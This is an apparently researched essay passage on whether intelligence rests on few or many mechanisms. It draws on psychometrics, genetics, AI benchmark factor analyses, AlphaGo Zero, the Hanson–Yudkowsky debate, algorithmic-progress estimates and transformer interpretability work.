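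Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. They think most tests use some of the same executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. A weak executive process can spoil performance on very different tests. Someone who forgets the result of the previous step will fail both a shape puzzle and an arithmetic problem, however good she is with shapes and numbers. In this theory, *g* summarises the overlap and does not cause anything.

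Process overlap theory comes closest to a compromise between the two views of intelligence. In this theory, a small group of executive processes limits performance on nearly every problem, but solving each problem also takes many specialised processes.

### Thousands of genetic variants

Researchers have compared people's test scores with millions of common one-letter differences in their DNA, looking for genes that largely determine how well people do. Studying what such a gene did might have revealed a central mechanism, but they have found only very small effects.

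In 2018 Jeanne Savage, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues combined data on 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. A score adding up the effects of variants across the genome predicted at most about 5 per cent of the variance in test results. Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied years of education, which is easier to measure in very large groups. In 2022 they reported 3,952 variants associated with years of education in a sample of about three million people. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with about a week and a half more schooling.

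The effects on test scores are equally slight. In 2014 Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues identified three common variants, each associated with about 0.3 IQ points per copy. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a variant of that size, carried on half of all chromosomes, accounts for

½ × 0.3² ÷ 15² = 0.02 per cent

of the variance. It would take 2,500 such variants to account for half of it, and most variants have smaller effects than this. Some of the association also reflects family circumstances, since the effects on education shrink when researchers compare brothers and sisters.

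Differences in test scores therefore have many small genetic causes. Intelligence need not have as many mechanisms, because thousands of genes can affect how well a single mechanism works. For example, people grow taller largely through one process, the lengthening of bones near their ends, yet in 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues found about 12,000 variants associated with height in data on 5.4 million people.

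### What differences between people leave out

Nearly everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in how fast people run, even though running requires legs. Similarly, a mechanism that works about equally well in every healthy brain could be essential to general intelligence without affecting *g*.

Grace (2015) makes the related point in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the cleverest people may just have better copies of the same design. Grace is replying to a common argument that AI will pass through the whole human range very quickly. The argument is that the cleverest and least clever people have almost identical brains, so only a small improvement separates them.

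Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank is as slow as an early motor car, but it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Fixing it could take an afternoon, while turning the early motor car into a rocket car might take two centuries. We therefore can't infer much about how hard rocket cars were to invent from the small difference between a broken one and a working one.

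Harmful mutations could cause similar differences between people. Suppose each child acquires one new, slightly harmful mutation on average, and natural selection removes one per cent of the existing ones each generation. The number settles at about 100 per person, where gains and losses balance, and chance leaves most people with between 80 and 120. This would happen whether the brain ran on one mechanism or a thousand. But Grace adds that the spread would be informative if the harm a mutation did was closely related to how hard it was to design an improvement.

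She thinks harmful mutations could well account for a large share of the variation, but she does not claim to know how much. In 2016 Andrea Ganna and colleagues found that people with a larger number of rare, gene-disrupting mutations had slightly less education, particularly if the mutations affected genes active in the brain. But the variants in the large studies of intelligence are mostly common ones, which natural selection has not removed, so recent harmful mutations are probably only part of the explanation.

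### General factors in AI models

Researchers can apply Spearman's approach to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI systems, as a test. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, point out that there had been too few capable models to do this until shortly before their study. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models and found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

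Later studies have mostly found one or two main factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that two summarised the scores best. Some of these studies used factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of Spearman's work. Others used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

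| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66% of the variance, and one narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |
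| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Principal components and prediction of missing scores | Two components with over 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a set of similar benchmarks will give a larger first factor than a varied set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had only 23 per cent of the possible scores, and their figure of 90 per cent comes from groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores. Still, they could predict a model's other scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a typical error of about four points. *ADELE technical blog* interprets the disagreement between one factor and three as a sign that the tests covered too narrow a range of abilities.

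Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on the same pattern. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI can work out which of two benchmarks is harder when the same models have taken both, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder ones. *Benchmark correlations*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

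These results don't show that language models think as people do. Thomson's model, mutualism and Spearman's single ability all lead to positive correlations, so two minds with completely different designs could both have a general factor.

### An uneven profile

Models' abilities are very uneven compared with people's, even though a dominant factor suggests that models are about equally good at everything. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence in *A Definition of AGI* as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided human abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis.

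| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system that scored 90 but got no points for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, which would limit it far more than a reader would expect from a loss of ten points. The total also depends on their choice to weight the abilities equally. The scores date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since then.

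Newer AI models still have uneven abilities. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, first gave models from 2024 parts of a standard adult IQ test. Most scored above the 98th human percentile on verbal and memory tasks but below the 1st percentile on visual reasoning. The researchers then gave harder tests of their own to models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

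One of these tests gave models up to four balanced scales and asked them to work out what would balance another. Problems with the same mathematics were presented in words and in pictures. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the problems in words but improved much more slowly on the pictures. If a single reasoning ability were all that mattered, the format should have made little difference. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' architecture but acknowledge that the models may have had too little visual training data.

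*A Definition of AGI* and the factor studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. If every pupil in a school is better at French than at mathematics, the pupils who are best at French may still be the best at mathematics. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI systems. Their profiles had similar shapes, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest, but some systems were better overall. A factor analysis of these systems would detect the differences in overall level but miss the shared shape.

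*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted models and several groups of people on the same scales. It used four abilities because a single one could not rank models and people together sensibly. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. This result is tentative because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and the calculations gave a consistent set of four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

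### Why scores could rise together

Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Release date can similarly link AI models' scores on different benchmarks. Developers train newer models with more computing power and better methods, so a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks when the models compared have a wide range of release dates.

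Krakauer tried to remove the effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the date explains some of the general factor but not most of it. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in how much data their developers used. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, scored higher on the general factor, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

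A shared cause like this can produce high correlations between skills that have nothing else in common. If the scale of training explained 70 per cent of the variance on each of two benchmarks, the two would correlate at 0.7 even if models learned the skills entirely separately. Training data could have the same effect. Large collections of web text contain law, chemistry and computer code, so a model trained on more web text gets more practice at all three. Most developers also use overlapping collections, which would help to explain why their models have such similar strengths.

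Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, and improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

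In the analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variance. A much smaller component, only just distinguishable from chance, separated models that were good at long computer tasks from models that were good at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this smaller component were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding and similar work. In a deep world, one would expect that effort to make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

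Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialised. On five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the next six months, but each group had only seven models. After he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He took this to mean that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but most of the negative correlation is a product of the method. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it leaves five numbers that add up to about zero for each model, so their correlations must average close to −0.25.

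Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has worked on. Scores should follow the general factor if the deep explanation is right, but not if the contingent one is. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because they do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual. A developer could avoid this problem by giving one of two identical models extra training in a single subject, then comparing the two on all other subjects.

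## AlphaGo Zero and language models: how many ideas it took

Test scores cannot show how many mechanisms produce an AI model's abilities, but its developers know what they built into it, so we can count the ideas in a successful system and ask how much each contributed. The Go program AlphaGo Zero was early and much-debated evidence that few ideas are needed. Language models are a better test because they can do much more.

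### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and there are far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. That version first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In October 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

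1. A neural network with random connections receives the current board and the last few positions. It gives a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 to 1.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. At each step it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average estimate from positions it has already examined beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *p*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is how often it has tried the move, so neglected moves get their turn.
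3. The program favours the moves it explored most. These are usually much better than the moves the network would have chosen without looking ahead.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, where π is the probability that the search gave each move. This brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to those of the search.
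6. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version.

AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than earlier versions. As DeepMind (2017) explains, those versions had one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. They also used some hand-designed inputs and judged positions partly by playing fast, random games to the end. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, without the hand-designed inputs or the random games.

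Silver and colleagues measured the effect of two design changes by training four versions of the program on the same set of games. The first change was to use a residual network, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. This added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The second change, merging the two networks into one, added about 600 more. A player who is 600 points ahead should win about 97 per cent of games.

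They also ran a tournament with a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, with the same learning method and architecture plus human games and hand-designed inputs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version of 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without the search | 3,055 |

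Looking ahead added more than 2,100 points, far more than either change to the network. The table also helps separate the effect of the new design from the effect of discarding human knowledge. Master, which had the new design but kept the human games, was 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games, was only 327 points above Master.

So a handful of ideas accounts for most of AlphaGo Zero's strength, and several came from elsewhere. Researchers had developed residual networks for recognising images, and Go programs had used a similar kind of search for about a decade. The method also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, given only the rules.

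### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, an AI could not make rapid gains because it would have to acquire accumulated human knowledge piece by piece. AlphaGo Zero played better without using centuries of human tactics. Hanson had also expected AI to need specialised components from many companies, but one laboratory had built this program from a few simple parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI improving itself.

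Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that a Go program can create its own practice games. He thought Hanson could still argue that the real world is full of facts that even a fast machine would struggle to learn. Yudkowsky wanted this assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with wide uses. Computers sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes better predictions than people in many fields. Nobody had come close to human-level AI by combining such tools, and AlphaGo Zero added only one more. He expected broad tasks to need complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson (2018) compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake,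 which should hardly change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. He wrote that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson was right that a Go program cannot show how complicated a general mind must be. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program can test any idea perfectly and easily. When DeepMind turned to StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, its program began by imitating human games. But in his reply Hanson overlooks that AlphaGo Zero replaced several older tools. If new tools regularly make old ones unnecessary, the number of tools need not keep growing.

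Hanson said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, and at the time he could point only to the human brain. Language models are now another example, and their arrival looks very much like Hanson's second earthquake. About three years after Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented beneath it that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. They had a simple design and used a great deal of computing power, they did better than many specialised programs without extra training, and GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly by being larger.

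### Six landmarks or thirty-six innovations

The blogger Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's language models. His dates are approximate, and some refer to when an idea became widely used. The table compares them with the dates of early papers.

| Idea | Early paper | Alexander's date |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of artificial neurons | 1943 | 1950s |
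| Networks with several layers | 1965–67 | 1967 |
| Deep learning on a large scale | 2012 | 2010 |
| The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models | 2017 | 2017 |
| Training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour | 2017 | 2022 |
| Having a model reason step by step before it answers | 2022 | 2024 |

The list leaves out backpropagation, the method for working out how each connection in a network should change. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986, and deep learning would hardly have been possible without it. The list also leaves out training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which has greatly improved models' reasoning since 2024.

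Alexander uses the list to estimate how soon another big idea might arrive. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* years. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by this rule there is an even chance of a comparable idea within nine years and a one in four chance within three. But the estimate depends on which ideas count as comparable. If step-by-step reasoning was as important as the transformer, the count starts in 2024 instead, and there is an even chance of the next big idea within two years.

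We can also describe the same systems in much more detail. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in the main training stage of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2. Six and 36 are both reasonable counts, so we learn little from the number of ideas until we know how much each one contributed.

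### Two changes and most of the gain

Researchers usually measure the value of an innovation by how much computing it saves. If a new method predicts text as well as the old one with a tenth of the computing, it is ten times more efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

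They first changed one component at a time in a small transformer and measured how much more or less computing it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Together, all the changes, including the switch from the LSTM, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested raised the total to only about 76.

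The rest of the gain appeared when they trained networks of different sizes. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. This can happen if errors fall faster in the new design as computing increases. Suppose, with made-up exponents, that the old design's error is proportional to *C*^−0.08 and the new design's to *C*^−0.10, where *C* is the amount of computing. The gain is then proportional to

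*C*^(1 − 0.08/0.10) = *C*^0.2,

so it grows about 2.5 times with every hundredfold increase in computing.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the measured trends to the amount of computing typical of a notable model in 2023. They also added Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. Developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and DeepMind found a better balance between the two.

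| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Together** | **about 3,360 times** | **100%** |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on logarithms. For example, if one gain were tenfold and another hundredfold, the first would account for one third of the total and the second for two thirds.

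Two changes therefore produced 88 per cent of the estimated gain, but only for developers with a lot of computing power. For a very small model, all the innovations together might bring only about a 20-fold gain, which is less than computer chips would have improved in ten years.

These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 6,000 times as many. An earlier version of the study estimated a total gain of 6,930 times, twice the later figure, although the two largest changes still accounted for 89 per cent of it. Ho's figure of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the final estimate, and the difference is unexplained. Even if small innovations made up all of that difference, the two large changes would still account for about 72 per cent of the total.

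More importantly, the transformer combines several ideas. One is attention, which lets each word draw on other words in the text and which researchers had introduced for translation in 2014. The transformer also uses shortcut connections like those in AlphaGo Zero and a method of keeping signals within a stable range. Gundlach and colleagues treat the whole package as one change. If each part is counted separately, most of the gain comes from perhaps five or ten ideas, which is still a small number.

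### Better text as well as better designs

The study tested designs and training methods but not the text that models learn from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better text with those from better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections. On ten fairly easy tests, better text brought a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

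This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues because the two studies cover different periods. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the comparison starts after the largest change, the switch to transformers. After that switch, small models gained more from better text than from further changes to the recipe.

The improvement in text supports Hanson's emphasis on content. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a much wider range of pages, and its developers trained a program to choose those that would most improve a model. But Hanson's position in 2008 would suggest that people had to write out the knowledge in a special form or build a separate component for each subject, and nobody had to do either.

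Patel and Han warn against concluding that the recipes mattered little. Large models may benefit less from careful selection because they have room for lower-quality material. Many improvements to the recipes were also valuable because they made it possible to train very large models at all, which small experiments cannot show.

Sometimes one advance also makes another possible. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because language models had become good enough to solve some problems without it. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Adding up each advance's separate contribution can miss this dependence.

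### Few ideas without a sudden jump

If intelligence depends on a few ideas, we might expect each discovery to bring a sudden leap. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument and replies that people have invented many simple and valuable things, but these have rarely caused a jump in progress.

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group chose some of the trends because they seemed likely to contain such a jump, so a typical technology probably has fewer. Grace's earlier review of progress in chess, Go and several other areas of computing found that algorithms mostly improved in small steps, according to the summary in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

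The transformer shows how a large idea can still produce fairly smooth progress. Google researchers published the design in 2017, but its estimated 352-fold advantage did not appear then because nobody was training models on the scale of 2023. The advantage grew as developers spent more on computing. An idea like this may also look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers can take some time to realise how important it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computing power to use them.

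Hanson's case for steady progress rests partly on citation counts. Some papers are cited far more than others, but the distribution is nearly the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasons that if a few big advances dominated machine learning, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. He expected to find no large difference, but he had not checked.

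The common pattern is already very unequal. A curve that Filippo Radicchi and colleagues fitted to it in 2008 implies that the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of citations, and the top 10 per cent about 44 per cent. Machine learning could match this curve and still depend heavily on a few papers. The curve also describes a whole field well but gives little information about its most cited papers. The dispute is largely about discoveries like the transformer, and the paper that introduced it has well over 100,000 citations. Hanson admitted that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its contribution. If so, they could not show which fields depend on big discoveries.

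### What a short list leaves out

These systems can be harder to build than a short list of ideas suggests. Yudkowsky himself thought other companies might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind had special expertise in making existing ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues found that some changes saved little computing but made training more reliable. A change that keeps a long training run from failing may be essential even if it barely improves measured efficiency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's superiority over GPT-3 to many small improvements.

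This engineering may still be weak evidence about how many mechanisms intelligence needs, because much of it spreads calculations across thousands of chips and doesn't affect how a model learns. But laboratories no longer publish most of their methods, so outsiders can't tell how many of the unpublished changes affect learning.

Much of the progress also came from greater computing power. Methods became 22,000 times more efficient by Ho's estimate, while the computing power that developers used grew about ten million times. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for roughly three fifths of the combined growth. A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that hardware could explain AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, then a leading chess program. AlphaZero's chips had perhaps 5,000 times the processing power, or about twelve doublings, and the reader guessed that each doubling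 was worth about 20 rating points, which would be enough to explain the result. The objection was fair in 2017, but Stockfish later adopted a small neural network of its own, and since 2024 it has relied on neural networks alone to judge positions.

The finished network is far more complicated than its design. GPT-2's design fits in about 300 lines of code, not counting the software libraries it relies on. GPT-3 has nearly the same design, but its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. So the answer to Hanson's question about the complexity of broad systems depends on whether one measures the design or what the model learned. People designed only a small part of the system and training produced the rest, much as Karnofsky and Berger had suggested in 2016.

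### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several predictions in the debate, and in the exchanges that followed it, that we can now compare with what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better supported by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's huge database of hand-written facts, a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| How important would computing power be? | Very | Much less than algorithms | Hanson |
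| Would AI projects converge on similar designs and share improvements? | Yes | Sharing would be difficult | Hanson |
| Would AI need knowledge that people had accumulated? | Yes, a great deal | A good architecture could do without much of it | Hanson on language models, Yudkowsky on Go |
| How many new insights would AI need? | Many, mostly small | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Yudkowsky on the share of measured gains, Hanson on the number of changes |

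Yudkowsky's worst mistake was his 2008 guess that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or even on one from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but anyone who relied on it would not have expected developers to spend billions of dollars on chips.

Hanson's worst mistake was probably about how an AI would acquire its knowledge. He was right that it would need a lot of human knowledge, but he thought people might have to enter much of it by hand before a system could learn well by reading. Language models learned from ordinary text with one general procedure. He also told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away (Bergal 2019). He means systems that can do nearly all human jobs, so that forecast could still prove correct. But a single model can now write software, discuss medicine and solve difficult math problems,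 which is hard to reconcile with his expectation of slow progress from one field to the next.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement, about whether one AI system could leave the rest of the world behind, remains unresolved. Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 led its competitors by a year or two before they caught up. Several companies now have models of similar ability, as Hanson would have predicted. But Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about an AI that could improve itself with little human help, which GPT-3 could not do.

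## Language models: which features of brains they have and lack

Engineers chose the ideas behind language models because they worked, and seldom because they resembled something in a brain, so the models are useful evidence on whether general intelligence requires mechanisms like a brain's. But a list of what the engineers left out wouldn't tell us which features of brains the models lack, because training can produce features that nobody designed, and software around the network can supply others.

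### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all language models are transformers, which work as follows.

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers. In GPT-3 each list has 12,288 numbers.
2. In an attention step, the network compares each token with itself and the tokens before it. Each comparison gives a score, and the network converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If there were only two tokens to compare, with scores of 2 and 0, their shares would be *e*² ÷ (*e*² + 1), or 88 per cent, and 12 per cent. The network then adds information from those tokens to the current token's list in these proportions. In "Maria lost her keys, so she", this lets "she" pick up information from "Maria".
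3. Another set of connections processes each token's list separately. Much of the model's factual knowledge seems to be stored here.
4. These two steps make up one layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer adds its results to the lists without replacing them, so later layers can read what earlier ones wrote.
5. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.
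6. In training, the prediction error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the connections to reduce this error over trillions of tokens.
7. In use, software chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Nothing in this design is specific to grammar, chemistry or planning. Whatever a model can do in those areas comes from training.

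### The features compared

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compared Anthropic's language model Claude with the human brain. The table covers the features they discuss and a few others. "Designed in" means engineers built the feature, and "learned" means it came from training.

| Feature | In a brain | In a typical language model of late 2026 | Status |
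|---|---|---|---|
| Local recurrence | Signals loop between neurons, even without new input | Signals pass through the layers once per token, but the model can read back its own text | Absent within a pass; the loop through text is designed in |
| Lasting memory of single events | One experience can leave a memory for life | A conversation does not change the connections, but saved notes and files can carry information over | Supplied by outside software |
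| Learning while in use | Connections keep changing | The model adapts to examples in the current text, but its connections stay fixed | Learned within one text, otherwise absent |
| Built-in drives | Hunger, pain and other signals guide behaviour and learning | Rewards shape the model in training, but it has no bodily needs | Absent |
| A body | Senses and muscles | Some models can operate a computer or a robot | Absent, or supplied from outside |
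| A shared workspace | Many areas can use the same information | Many parts of the network read from a small set of patterns | Learned |
| Specialised parts | Partly inborn, partly learned | Some groups of units serve particular tasks | Learned |

Recurrence is the hardest of these features to classify. Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference, because a transformer only responds to input. But a stack of 96 layers can do the same work as a loop that runs 96 times. For longer reasoning, a model has to write out its steps and read them back, whereas a person can think for an hour without writing anything. Some recent models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), have layers that carry a running summary from one token to the next.

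### A workspace that nobody designed

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and share information through a "global workspace". The workspace can take in only a little information at a time, which is then available for speech, reasoning and planning. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later suggested how neurons with long connections could form such a workspace.

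In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for information that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in a token's list at one layer affects what the model says, either at once or later in the text. If *h*ₗ is the list at layer *l* and *h* is the list after the last layer, they calculated

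*J*ₗ = the average of ∂*h* ÷ ∂*h*ₗ

over 1,000 passages. *J*ₗ is a grid of numbers that records how strongly each part of the final list responds to each part of the earlier one. By applying it to the list at that layer and then using the model's normal method for choosing words, they obtained a ranking of the words the model was disposed to say. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and the patterns it finds the J-space.

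The averaging is important because a pattern might raise the probability of "France" in one passage by accident. If it does so across unrelated passages, it probably represents France.

They tested whether these patterns behave like the contents of a workspace, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

- **Reporting.** They asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer", and when they swapped in the pattern for "rugby", Claude said "rugby". In a broader test, they split each concept's pattern into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the rest, although the J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance.
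- **Deliberate control.** When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens.
- **Reasoning.** They gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete. The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps of this kind succeeded in 70 per cent of trials.
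- **Flexible use.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.
- **Selectivity.** Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Asked to name the language, it said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

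They also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token. With the heaviest suppression, Claude failed nearly all the two-step questions but could still judge the mood of a sentence and answer multiple-choice questions. Anthropic goes further in its public summary, saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". But Claude did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps, so it must have kept some ability to reason.

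The J-space can hold only a few unrelated ideas at once. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, its J-space held about six at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace in the model even before its training as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce one.

Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found only part of what the theory describes in the brain. They did not find clearly separate processors competing for entry, and the sharing happens within one pass through the layers, without recurrent loops. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They think the lens misses part of the workspace because it can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and they don't yet know what determines which information enters the workspace.

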